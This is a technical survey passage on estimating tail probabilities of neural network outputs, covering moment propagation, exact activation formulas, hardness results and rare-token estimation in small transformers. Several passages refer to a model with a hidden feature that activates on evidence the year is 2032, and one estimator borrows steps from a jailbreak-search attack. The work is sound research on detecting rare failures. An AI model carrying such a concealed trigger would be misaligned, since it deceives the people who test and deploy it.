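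The log-likelihood of held-out claims shows whether the heavier tail fits real data:

| Compared with | CF-VI's lead, all claims (nats per claim) | CF-VI's lead, largest 0.1% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic variational inference | 0.069 | 40.7 |
| Power series | between 0.069 and 0.115 | 89.6 |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | 0.115 | between 40.7 and 89.6 |

The last method makes only the readout weights random, so its output is Gaussian too. A lead of 40.7 nats on the largest claims means that CF-VI gave them a density about 5 × 10¹⁷ times higher on geometric average. These claims are one in a thousand, so they contribute 0.041 nats to the overall lead of 0.069, more than half of it. On a test set without them, the methods would have looked nearly equal. The scores are for complete methods, so part of the gap may come from training.

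Sampling with 100,000 draws instead of 10 took nearly 280 times as long but closed only 36% of the gap to CF-VI on the largest 1% of claims. On those claims, sampling did worse than deterministic variational inference at every sample size.

On standard benchmarks, which hardly involve rare events, the advantage is much smaller. On the eight regression datasets, CF-VI tied with the diagonal version of deterministic variational inference for average rank in test log-likelihood (2.75), slightly behind an ensemble of five ordinary networks (2.63). On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 3.1%, compared with 4.8% for the next best method. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, its gap was 2.5%, and several methods did better, including deterministic variational inference at 1.4%.

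### The limits of one exact layer

CF-Prop is exact for a single random layer with a fixed input and a fixed readout. Any earlier layers must have fixed weights, so the result omits uncertainty about those weights. The method also requires the neurons to be independent, because it multiplies their characteristic functions. A second random layer breaks this condition because its neurons all receive the same random activations. Thompson and colleagues regard the inability to capture correlations as the method's greatest limitation and suggest low-rank approximations of the correlations as future work.

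When training does need the density, their software inverts the Fourier transform on a grid that extends ten standard deviations either side of the mean, which they say can cause mild errors for heavy-tailed outputs. Rounding also prevents the inversion from recovering densities below about 10⁻¹⁶ of the peak in ordinary double precision.

CF-Prop removes the error of propagation, but even an exact calculation for q can be wrong about the true posterior. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that variational inference with independent weights does well on standard regression tests but can fail catastrophically when the test points lie in a gap between clusters of training data. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), such networks were often more confident between two clusters than at the clusters. The gap experiment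 with the sine curve used samples from q as its reference, so it could not detect this error.

The method also does not carry over directly to a trained network with fixed weights and a random input. In that case the neurons are correlated from the first layer on, so the product rule that makes CF-Prop exact no longer applies.

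## Tracking the full covariance matrix (2018 to 2026)

Full covariance propagation avoids the errors of the diagonal approximation by keeping the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer. Propagating these covariances through the activation function is the difficult step. Until 2026, the exact formulas for it in the neural network literature either covered only special cases or contained an infinite series.

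### One double integral per pair of neurons

Let y₁ and y₂ be two Gaussian pre-activations with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and covariance c. If g is the activation function, the covariance of the outputs is

E[g(y₁)g(y₂)] − E[g(y₁)] E[g(y₂)].

The last two averages each involve only one neuron, and for a ReLU, the short formulas from assumed density filtering give their values. The first is a two-dimensional integral that depends on all five parameters. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 such integrals, one for each pair of neurons.

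Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, solved the integral for ReLUs whose pre-activations have mean zero. They used an extension of Price's theorem, a result from signal processing. By this theorem, differentiating a Gaussian average with respect to the covariance c is the same as differentiating the function inside it once with respect to each variable. Two derivatives turn a ReLU into a spike at zero. The second derivative of E[ReLU(y₁)ReLU(y₂)] with respect to c is therefore the joint density at the origin, 1/(2π√(σ₁²σ₂² − c²)). Integrating twice gives

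E[ReLU(y₁)ReLU(y₂)] = [c arcsin(c/(σ₁σ₂)) + √(σ₁²σ₂² − c²)]/(2π) + c/4.

Pre-activations in real networks seldom have mean zero, because neurons have biases and ReLU outputs are never negative. For deeper networks, Bibi and colleagues kept one ReLU layer and replaced everything before and after it with tangent approximations. On LeNet, a digit classifier, the variance measured from 75,000 random samples was 0.37 to 0.62 times the computed variance, depending on the output. If the outputs are Gaussian, a ratio of 0.5 makes the estimated tail probability at four sampled standard deviations 74 times too high. When Wright and colleagues ran the method on a similar network, the sampled variances were instead 1.38 to 1.73 times the computed ones.

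*Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the zero-mean assumption, but its formula contains an infinite series and takes different forms for correlations above and below 0.71.

### A power series in the covariance

Wright and colleagues found a series that works for many activation functions. Let mᵢ be the mean output of neuron i as a function of its mean input μᵢ, and let mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the k-th derivative of that function. Then

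Cov(g(y₁), g(y₂)) = c m₁⁽¹⁾m₂⁽¹⁾ + (c²/2) m₁⁽²⁾m₂⁽²⁾ + (c³/6) m₁⁽³⁾m₂⁽³⁾ + …,

with cᵏ/k! in front of the k-th term. For a smooth activation function, mᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Gaussian average of its k-th derivative. A ReLU has a kink, but averaging over a Gaussian smooths it out, so the derivatives of the mean still exist.

The proof uses Fourier transforms. The transform of the joint Gaussian density is a product of one factor per neuron and a single factor that contains c. Expanding that single factor in powers of c replaces the double integral with a sum of terms, each a product of two one-neuron integrals. Computing k terms for a layer of n neurons takes about kn² operations.

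With α = μ/σ, the first four derivatives for a ReLU are Φ(α), φ(α)/σ, −αφ(α)/σ² and (α² − 1)φ(α)/σ³. The leading term is therefore c times the probability that the first neuron is active times the probability that the second is active. Deterministic variational inference uses the same leading term and adds a fitted correction.

Take two ReLUs whose pre-activations have mean −1, variance 1 and covariance 0.5. Here Φ(−1) = 0.1587 and φ(−1) = 0.2420, so the terms are:

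- first: 0.5 × 0.1587² = 0.0126
- second: (0.25/2) × 0.2420² = 0.0073
- third: (0.125/6) × 0.2420² = 0.0012
- fourth: 0, because α² = 1

The sum is 0.0211 and the exact covariance is 0.0212. Linearisation at the mean gives zero, since both neurons are off there.

To find out how much accuracy a tail estimate needs, suppose the next neuron averages 100 of these ReLUs, with the same covariance between every pair of pre-activations. The table uses a threshold four (true) standard deviations above the mean:

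| Covariances used | Standard deviation of the average | Estimated probability of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (diagonal approximation) | 0.026 | 10⁻¹¹² |
| One term | 0.115 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two terms | 0.143 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Three terms | 0.147 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Exact | 0.147 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| True probability | 0.147 | 1.2 × 10⁻² |

Three terms are enough to get the variance right, but the last row is a disappointment. Even with exact covariances, the Gaussian tail formula is about 400 times too low. The neurons are correlated because they share a component of the input noise. When this component is high, it raises all the outputs together, but when it is low, most of them simply stay at zero. The average is therefore heavily skewed, and a wider layer would not help. (Skewness belongs to the third cumulant, which Wu and colleagues carry forward along with higher ones.)

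The series converges more slowly when the correlation is high. If the two pre-activations are identical, four terms give a covariance of 0.0642, which is 6% below the correct value of 0.0684.

On the digit classifier, Wright and colleagues' sampled variances were 1.001 to 1.009 times the computed ones, averaged over 200 noise distributions. If the output is Gaussian, a 0.9% error in the variance changes the tail probability at four standard deviations by about 8%. Memory is a bigger obstacle for this network, because its first layer has 25,088 outputs and the full covariance matrix of those outputs has 629 million entries.

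### Exact formulas

A product of two ReLUs is nonzero only when both are on. Its average is therefore the probability that both are on, times the average of y₁y₂ given that they are. Statisticians had studied averages of the second kind for decades, as moments of a truncated normal distribution. Manjunath and Wilhelm (2012), in *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density*, for example, extended a method from 1961. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, combined the two factors. Let ρ be the correlation, αᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ, ω₁ = (α₁ − ρα₂)/√(1 − ρ²) and ω₂ = (α₂ − ρα₁)/√(1 − ρ²). Then

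E[ReLU(y₁)ReLU(y₂)] = μ₂σ₁φ(α₁)Φ(ω₂) + μ₁σ₂φ(α₂)Φ(ω₁) + σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)φ₂ + (μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂)Φ₂,

where φ₂ and Φ₂ are the density and cumulative distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, evaluated at (α₁, α₂). Φ₂ is also the probability that both neurons are on. In the worked pair it is 6.25%, compared with 2.5% for independent neurons. The first two terms add up to −0.13640, the third is 0.07077 and the last is 0.09377, for a total of 0.02814. Subtracting the product of the means, 0.00694, leaves the covariance of 0.0212.

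Thompson and McCrory checked their formulas on a network with one hidden layer of 12 neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. The difference between the formulas' results and the sampling estimates shrank in proportion to 1/√N as the number of samples N rose from 1,000 to a million, as it would if all the error came from sampling. They note that with more layers, the method would need a Gaussian approximation at each one.

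In the same month Kuang and Lin published exact formulas for five activation functions: ReLU, sine, the Heaviside step (0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive ones), the probit (a smooth step based on Φ) and GELU. GELU(x) = xΦ(x) is a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. Their derivation avoids double integrals by using Stein's identity,

Cov(g(y₁), y₂) = c E[g′(y₁)],

which trades a factor of y₂ for a derivative. They apply it repeatedly to GELU, then obtain the ReLU formula as the limit of GELU(λx)/λ for large λ. The Heaviside covariance is simply Φ₂ − Φ(α₁)Φ(α₂). "Closed form" is slightly generous, because Φ₂ has no elementary formula. Kuang and Lin reduce it to a one-dimensional integral and evaluate that at ten points.

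Stein's identity also handles residual layers, which add their input to their output. Suppose y is standard normal and the layer returns y + ReLU(y). The two parts have variances 1 and 0.34, and the identity gives their covariance as 0.5, so the total variance is 1 + 0.34 + 2(0.5) = 2.34. Leaving out the covariance would give 1.34, and the Gaussian tail formula would then make the probability at four standard deviations about 500 times too small.

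### The 108-case benchmark

Kuang and Lin tested their method on 36 kinds of network, each with three inputs and one output. The networks have either five hidden layers of 400 neurons or 20 hidden layers of 100, use one of the five activation functions, and come with or without residual connections. Some have random weights, and the others, which include no Heaviside networks, were trained on ten random data points. Kuang and Lin tested each kind with input variances of 0.01, 1 and 100, for a total of 108 cases. They scored each case by the KL divergence from a Gaussian with the true mean and variance, both estimated from 20 runs of 65,536 quasi-random samples.

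At the largest input variance, these are the median ratios of each older method's divergence to that of exact moment matching:

| Older method | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Unscented transform, 1995 version | 33 |
| Linearisation | 340 |
| Unscented transform, 2002 (scaled) version | 2,000 |

The figure for linearisation excludes four networks whose results were not finite. These are presumably the Heaviside networks, where every derivative is zero, which makes the linearised variance zero too. Exact matching also beat linearisation in all 32 remaining cases at the smallest input variance.

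For small errors, the KL divergence between two Gaussians grows with the square of the error in the mean or standard deviation, so a ratio of 340 corresponds to an error roughly 18 times smaller. That is still a large improvement, but a tail estimate depends on the size of the remaining error, which could be 0.1% or 10% for the same ratio.

On the wide residual networks, the covariance calculation took 88 milliseconds, while running 65,536 samples took 1.79 seconds, so the calculation takes about as long as 3,200 samples. Those 3,200 random samples would determine the standard deviation of a roughly Gaussian output to within about 1.2%, without any Gaussian closure. Sampling is therefore a serious alternative if one only wants the mean and variance. The covariance calculation also scales worse with width, because multiplying the matrices takes time proportional to the cube of the width, while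 running the network takes time proportional to its square.

Kuang and Lin's comparison uses Bayesian GELU networks with one hidden layer on eleven regression datasets. Wright and colleagues' series became more accurate with each added term, from one to five, and the exact formula was better still, by about an order of magnitude in KL divergence. This is good evidence for the formula for a single neuron's variance, but it hardly tests covariances, because the hidden neurons are uncorrelated. Wright and colleagues had no closed formula for the variance of a GELU, so they computed it from the same series by pairing the neuron with itself. The number of terms matters because this makes the correlation 1, and the series then converges slowly.

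### A theorem about smooth averages

Kuang and Lin's theorem shows that exact matching is generally more accurate than linearisation when the input noise is small. It assumes that the input's standard deviation is proportional to a small number ε and that the layer is smooth, with bounded derivatives up to the fourth order. The distance between the true output Y and a Gaussian G is the largest difference between E[h(Y)] and E[h(G)] over all test functions h whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size. This distance is of order ε⁴ if G has the same mean and covariance as Y, but generally of order ε² if G comes from linearising the layer.

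The proof expands h around the mean of Y. The constant, linear and quadratic terms have the same average for Y and G because the two have the same mean and covariance. The cubic term depends on the third central moment of Y, which would normally be of order ε³. Here it is of order ε⁴, because Y is to leading order a linear function of a Gaussian, and a Gaussian's third central moment is zero. The rest of the expansion is also of order ε⁴. Linearisation is less accurate because its mean has an error of order ε².

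The theorem covers only smooth test functions, which excludes the step function that gives a tail probability. One could replace the step with a smooth ramp of width w. The ramp's fourth derivative is of order 1/w⁴, so the theorem would bound the error by something of order ε⁴/w⁴. But the output's standard deviation is of order ε, so w has to be much smaller than ε to distinguish a threshold at four standard deviations from one at 4.2. The bound then exceeds 1 and is useless here, because an error in a probability can never be larger than 1.

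The actual error in the tail shrinks slowly as the input noise decreases. For the function x + x²/2, with exact moments and a threshold four standard deviations above the output's mean, the Gaussian tail formula is too low by a factor of 8.5 when the input's standard deviation is 0.1, 3.6 when it is 0.05 and 2.0 when it is 0.025. The theorem requires a bounded slope, which this function lacks, but flattening the function far from zero would not change these figures. If the threshold instead stays at a fixed output value, the relative error grows as the noise decreases, as it did for the same function in the section on linearisation.

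The theorem covers GELU, probit and sine but not ReLU or Heaviside, whose derivatives jump or do not exist. Kuang and Lin extend it to networks with many layers by adding up each layer's error.

### Neurons that act as switches

Exact moment matching fails on an example from Kuang and Lin in which a neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability. The next neuron is a Heaviside step that outputs a weight a if this value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so its true output is always 0. But the Gaussian closure replaces the first neuron's output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which has a 2.3% probability of exceeding 3.

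The method gives the final output a mean of 0.023a and a standard deviation of 0.149a, and the errors in both grow without limit as a increases. Applying the Gaussian tail formula to this output gives a 30% probability of exceeding a/10 and a 0.07% probability of exceeding a/2. The true probabilities must be equal because the neuron can only output 0 or a, and here both are zero.

This is a false alarm, but a neuron that rarely switches on causes the opposite error. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a Gaussian with these moments exceeds 0.5 with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷, about 24,000 times too low. If the neuron switches on for one input in 1,000, the Gaussian estimate is below 10⁻⁵⁵.

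A Gaussian approximation can still badly underestimate tail probabilities when many switches are added together. The sum of 100 independent switches, each on 1% of the time, is more than four standard deviations above its mean with probability 0.34%, about 110 times the probability under a Gaussian. Keeping a separate Gaussian for each combination of switch settings would avoid this problem, but would require 2ⁿ Gaussians for n switches.

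The failures that matter in AI safety may well involve neurons of this kind. The model in the 2032 example must have some internal feature that is off on almost every input and changes what later layers do when it is on. Training can build such a feature even from ReLUs, by subtracting one steep ReLU from another so that the output rises quickly and then levels off. The accuracy of covariance propagation on random networks is weak evidence of its accuracy on a network with such a feature. There is little reason to expect one in Kuang and Lin's trained networks, which were trained on ten random points with a learning rate of one millionth. Wright and colleagues used a properly trained digit classifier, but they compared means and covariances. A feature that is on for one input in a million contributes almost nothing to these unless its effect is enormous.

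### No formula for attention

All of these formulas require an activation function that acts on each neuron separately. Softmax acts on all the scores together, dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. This is a minor problem at the output of a classifier. Wright and colleagues point out that one can stop at the scores, because the predicted label depends only on which score is highest.

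In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each attention layer inside the network uses softmax to set how much each earlier word contributes to the next step of the calculation. Kuang and Lin state that their derivation does not apply to softmax or attention, and describe the problem as apparently still open. With two words, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their scores, and even then there is no known closed formula for the mean when that difference is Gaussian. Wright and colleagues approximate this mean using a fitted constant.

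Even with an exact softmax formula, the Gaussian closure might be inaccurate. Each attention score is the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input, and products of Gaussian variables have heavier tails than a Gaussian. When the scores differ widely, softmax gives nearly all the weight to one word. A small change in the input can then move that weight to another word, so an attention layer can behave much like the switches above.

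## Bounds on the output distribution and the cost of exact answers (2024 to 2026)

Most of the methods so far approximate the output distribution with a single Gaussian and give no estimate of the error. Diamzon and Venturi write the exact output density of a network of any depth as an integral, but then linearise the network because the integral may be intractable. Complexity theory explains why no method can be exact, fast and general. Some recent methods control the error but are limited to small networks or few random inputs.

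### Why exact answers are expensive

A Boolean formula combines variables that are either true or false, for example (A or B) and (not A or C). Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Four of the eight possible assignments satisfy this example.

Feischl and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, turn any such formula into a small ReLU network whose inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The building block is a ramp made of two ReLUs, which is 0 for values up to 1/2 and 1 for values close to 1 or above. The network has three hidden layers:

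1. The first applies the ramp to each variable, or to one minus the variable where the formula has a "not".
2. The second adds up the results within each clause and applies the ramp, which gives 1 if the clause is true.
3. The third adds up the clauses, subtracts the number of clauses minus one, and applies the ramp again. The result is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

If the inputs are random bits, the average output is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, which is 0.5 in the example. If the formula has 30 variables and only one satisfying assignment, the network outputs 1 with probability of about one in a billion.

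Computing the average exactly therefore means counting satisfying assignments, which is one of the hardest problems in #P ("sharp P"), the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist when each proposed solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Averaging a deep ReLU network over its inputs is #P-hard. It is still #P-hard when the inputs are Gaussian, because steep ramps can turn them into bits with an error too small to affect the count.

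An approximate answer with a relative guarantee is no easier to get. An estimate within a factor of two of the true probability, or even a factor of a million, must be zero exactly when the true probability is zero. A fast algorithm for computing such an estimate could therefore decide whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, which would prove P = NP. An additive guarantee is much easier to get, since about 1.8 million random samples are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, however many inputs the network has.

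Tail probabilities are hard to compute even for a network with one hidden layer. Feischl and Zehetgruber show that the mean output of such a network is easy to compute for uniform inputs, with an explicit formula on a ball and a one-dimensional integral on a cube. They also encode Boolean formulas in a network with two hidden layers, the second of which is a single ReLU. Removing that ReLU does not change whether the output exceeds 1/2, so deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network has a nonzero probability of exceeding a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment.

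### What the result leaves open

These results concern the worst case, and the networks in the proofs were built only to encode formulas. Feischl and Zehetgruber expect typical random or trained networks to be easier, but they leave open whether any useful class of networks is. Sparse connections, bounded weights and low numerical precision are not enough to define such a class, because the hard networks can have all three. For random networks with a smooth activation function, spreading the sample points evenly gives faster convergence than their general limits would suggest, but this did not work reliably on functions resembling the hard cases. A network that fails only when many conditions hold at once, such as when it sees convincing evidence that the year is 2032, may be closer to the hard cases than to a random network.

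Feischl and Zehetgruber also argued that no algorithm could substantially beat the 1/√N error of sampling, where N is now the running time. They assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no algorithm can decide satisfiability much faster than trying every assignment when clauses can be long. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster counting algorithm. The translation from formulas to networks and the #P-hardness result do not depend on the hypothesis.

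A month later, Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2026), in *Fast Quadrature of Neural Networks via #SAT*, used the new algorithm in the opposite direction. They write the inputs in binary, express the network's arithmetic as one large formula, and recover the sum of the outputs over a fine grid from the number of satisfying assignments. For any fixed network, the error eventually shrinks faster than every power of N, but for a network with ten inputs and 100 parameters, the guaranteed rate beats the rate of sampling only when N has more than 2⁷⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ binary digits.

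Their experiments use an existing counting program instead and come close to a rare-event test. Each network is a "bump" that is zero except in a tiny part of the input cube, and the task is to estimate its average. Sampling used 134 million random inputs, which took slightly longer than counting:

| Network | Probability of a nonzero output | Error of counting | Error of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
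| Bump in a corner, 8 inputs | 1 in 10 million | 1.5% | 48% |
| Bump in a corner, 12 inputs | 1 in 2 trillion | 24% | 100% |
| Bump in the centre, 8 inputs | 1 in 10 million | 46% | 24% |

The two 8-input bumps are equally hard for sampling, with an expected error of 37%, so the difference between the measured errors of 48% and 24% is due to chance. With 12 inputs, no samples landed in the bump. Counting did well here, but the corner networks have only one hidden neuron. On the centred network, which has 17, counting was already less accurate than sampling.

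### Adding up the linear regions

A ReLU network divides its input space into convex regions with flat sides. Within a region, no neuron switches on or off, so the output is a linear function of the input. The probability that the output exceeds a threshold is therefore the sum, over all regions, of the probability that the input falls in the part of the region where the linear function exceeds that threshold. This calculation requires no Gaussian closure and keeps all the dependence between neurons.

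*Piecewise Linear Transformation* (Krapf, Hagn and colleagues, 2024) uses the regions to estimate the output density. The method cuts each region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and treats the input density as constant on each. It assigns the probability of each simplex to the output bin that contains the image of the simplex's centre. The result converges to the true distribution as the simplices and bins shrink, but dividing every edge into b parts turns one simplex into bᵈ simplices, where d is the number of random inputs.

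On 13 small datasets, the total variation distance from a large random sample was between 0.006 and 0.15, compared with 0.26 to 0.93 for Gast and Roth's diagonal moment matching. This is a clear improvement in the middle of the distribution, but distances of this size do not guarantee accuracy in the tail.

Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, compute guaranteed limits on the cumulative distribution function, the probability F(y) that the output is at most y. For activation functions that are not piecewise linear, such as tanh, they first build two ReLU networks, one never above the original and one never below it. Where the activation function curves upwards, chords bound it from above and tangents from below; where it curves downwards, the roles are reversed. They also bound the input density from above and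 below by a constant on each simplex. The upper limit on F(y) is then

the integral of the upper density over all inputs where the lower network's output is at most y,

and the lower limit uses the lower density and the upper network. Using more chords and smaller simplices brings both limits closer to F.

The tests had only one to three random inputs. The largest network described had hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and the gap between the limits averaged 0.013. On networks for the Iris and Wine datasets, the average gap ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076. The limits were tight enough to expose errors in other methods. For the first network, piecewise linear transformation gave values outside the limits at 18 of 20 points on average. Even estimates from 100 million samples fell outside at 7 of the 20. Kofnov and colleagues explain that the limits are very close together where F is flat,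 so a tiny error can put an estimate outside them.

They do not report gaps for the tail separately. F is flat there, which helps, but in the upper tail the lower bound on F need not reach 1, because the lower density leaves out some probability everywhere. The probability of exceeding t is 1 − F(t), so if the bound levels off at 0.99, the method cannot guarantee a failure probability below 1%, however high t is.

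One could avoid this by applying the method to the negated output, so that the integral covers only the failing inputs. For a ReLU network, if the upper density is at most 10% above the lower one on every simplex there, the two bounds on the failure probability also differ by at most 10%. This guarantee is relative, but it takes a lot of computation. Five standard deviations from the mean, a Gaussian density changes by 10% over a distance of 0.02 standard deviations. Covering a failure region one standard deviation across would take about 125,000 cubes of that width with three random inputs and about 10¹⁷ with ten.

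The number of linear regions is a second obstacle. Kofnov and colleagues state that it grows at most on the order of the width raised to the power of the number of random inputs times the number of layers. For three layers of 32 neurons, that is about 33,000 regions with one random input and 35 trillion with three, although real networks may have far fewer.

The input must also have bounded support, so a Gaussian input has to be truncated. Truncating a single Gaussian input at four standard deviations on each side discards a probability of 0.006%, which is 63 times the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

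### Splitting a Gaussian at a kink

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities. If the components are narrow, most of them lie on one side or the other of a neuron's kink, where the ReLU is linear and a Gaussian stays Gaussian. Zhang and Shin (2021), as described by Krapf and colleagues, approximate the input with a mixture and propagate each component with the unscented transform. They demonstrated the method for one activation layer.

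Take again the single ReLU with a standard normal input, whose output exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. The Gaussian tail formula with exact moments was 320 times too low. Now replace the input with seven Gaussians centred at −3, −2, …, 3, each with standard deviation 0.5, and make the weight of the one at m proportional to exp(−m²/1.5). Then compute the exact mean and standard deviation of each component after the ReLU, and apply the tail formula to each one separately:

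| Centre | Weight | Mean after ReLU | Standard deviation after ReLU | Contribution to P(output > 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −2 | 3.3% | 0.000 | less than 0.01 | 0 |
| −1 | 23.7% | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0 | 46.1% | 0.199 | 0.292 | 0 |
| 1 | 23.7% | 1.004 | 0.490 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.0728% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.000 | 0.500 | 0.0571% |

The contributions add up to 0.130%, only 3% below the true value. The component at zero straddles the kink, so a Gaussian describes its output badly. This has little effect on the total because the component is so far below the threshold.

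At a threshold of 6, the same seven components give a probability almost 900 times too low. The outermost component is centred at 3, so the mixture has too little probability beyond 6. Adding components at ±4, ±5 and ±6 brings the error back to 3%, but these six have a combined weight of only 0.002%, so a mixture fitted to typical inputs would leave them out.

With a component at every whole number, the mixture density is within 5% of the standard normal density everywhere, even far into the tails. The mixture therefore gives any event nearly the right probability, for any network, as long as each component is propagated accurately. Accurate propagation is harder in deeper networks, because a component that avoids the kinks in one layer may straddle a kink in the next and need splitting again.

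The number of components also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting every input seven ways takes 343 components for three inputs and 282 million for ten. Splitting along only one direction keeps the number small, but it has to be the direction that leads to failure, which the first-order reliability method searches for.

General theorems bound the output error caused by an imperfect mixture. Passing two distributions through the same network cannot increase their total variation distance, and it multiplies their Wasserstein distance by at most the network's steepest slope. Neither bound is much use for rare events. For example, if the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true outputs is 0.001, the tail probability could still be off by 0.01 even after moving the threshold by 0.1 to allow for error.

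### Additive and relative guarantees

If a method estimates a failure probability of 0.000001 with a guaranteed additive error of at most 0.001, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to about a thousand times the estimate. An estimate of zero would have almost the same guarantee. The result is therefore useful only if a failure rate of one in a thousand is acceptable.

Sampling provides nearly the same assurance with much less computation. About 3,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001. If the probability is 0.001 or more, the chance of seeing no failures in about 13,800 runs is at most one in a million. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of random inputs. A deterministic bound removes the remaining doubt, but it adds information about a rare event only if its gap is smaller than the event's probability.

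## Tails fitted to language-model activations (2024 to 2026)

A tail estimate from propagated moments can be wrong because the moments are inaccurate or because the method for turning them into a probability is inaccurate. Experiments on small language models isolate the second source of error. They measure the statistics of the network's last layer by running it on random inputs, fit a distribution to them, and use the fit to estimate the probability of values far beyond any in the sample. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes this as a hybrid of ordinary sampling and the family of methods that includes covariance propagation. If the fitted distribution has the wrong tail, computing the same moments with a perfect propagation formula would not correct the estimate.

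### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs come from eight distributions over strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), including hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code that end in a colon. Each token in a string is drawn independently. The model always outputs the token with the highest score, or logit, out of a vocabulary of about 48,000, so all the randomness is in the input. The rare event is that the model outputs one particular token, fixed in advance.

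For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They obtained the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs, but allowed each estimator only about as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, plain sampling gives an estimate of zero for most of the targets.

Their simplest estimator, Gaussian logit difference, is essentially the Gaussian tail formula with sampled moments. On each random input, it records the target's logit minus the largest logit, which is zero when the target's logit is the largest and negative otherwise. It then uses the formula to estimate the probability that this difference reaches zero. If the difference is roughly normal, 65,536 samples determine its standard deviation to within about 0.3%, which changes the probability at five standard deviations by only 7%. Any larger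 error must come from the distribution's departure from a normal shape.

### Recombining two halves of the activations

Hilton recalls that the team began by modelling the logits as Gaussian and found that the body of the distribution was a poor guide to its tails. What proved useful was that a Gaussian splits into independent parts. Quadratic logit decomposition keeps the split and drops the Gaussian:

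1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last hidden vector, the one that a final matrix turns into logits.
2. Whiten these vectors, meaning subtract their mean and change coordinates so that the components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target token wins, and call its direction d.
4. Split each whitened vector into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it.
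5. Combine every a with every b. The estimate is the fraction of these n² synthetic vectors for which the target wins.

Step 3 is the first-order reliability method's search for the most probable failing point, but in the last layer instead of the input. The reliability method would then return Q(β), whereas this method takes the shape of both parts from the samples. Step 5 takes little computation because the values of a that work for a given b form an interval. After sorting the a's, a computer can count the successes without forming all the pairs.

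Suppose the target wins only if a and b each exceed a level that each reaches on about one input in 32,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about two such a's and two such b's, probably on four different inputs. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, about four of which succeed. The estimate is therefore about one in a billion, which is correct if the two parts are independent. The method also needs both parts to contribute, because recombination can't produce a one-in-a-billion value of a that is missing from the sample.

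Whitening removes correlation but not dependence. If large a's and large b's never occur on the same input, the true probability is zero and the estimate is still one in a billion. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in 32,000, and the estimate is 32,000 times too low. Events this rare barely affect the correlation, so whitening cannot remove the dependence between them.

### The ranking in 2024

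The rival estimators use importance sampling, drawing inputs from a distribution altered to make the target more likely. One version raises the probability of each token separately, based on a gradient estimate of how much that token would increase the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to favour those with a high target logit. Its steps come from an attack that searches for jailbreak prompts. Both versions need to find inputs that trigger the target.

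Wu and Hilton scored every estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss. The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, fitting the three constants separately for each method, model and input distribution. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
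| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant represents plain sampling, which after the fit can do little more than give every token the same estimate. Under this loss, the best constant estimate is the average of the true probabilities. If those were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the estimate would be about one in a million and its loss would be 2.39, close to the measured values. At the other end of the table, a loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

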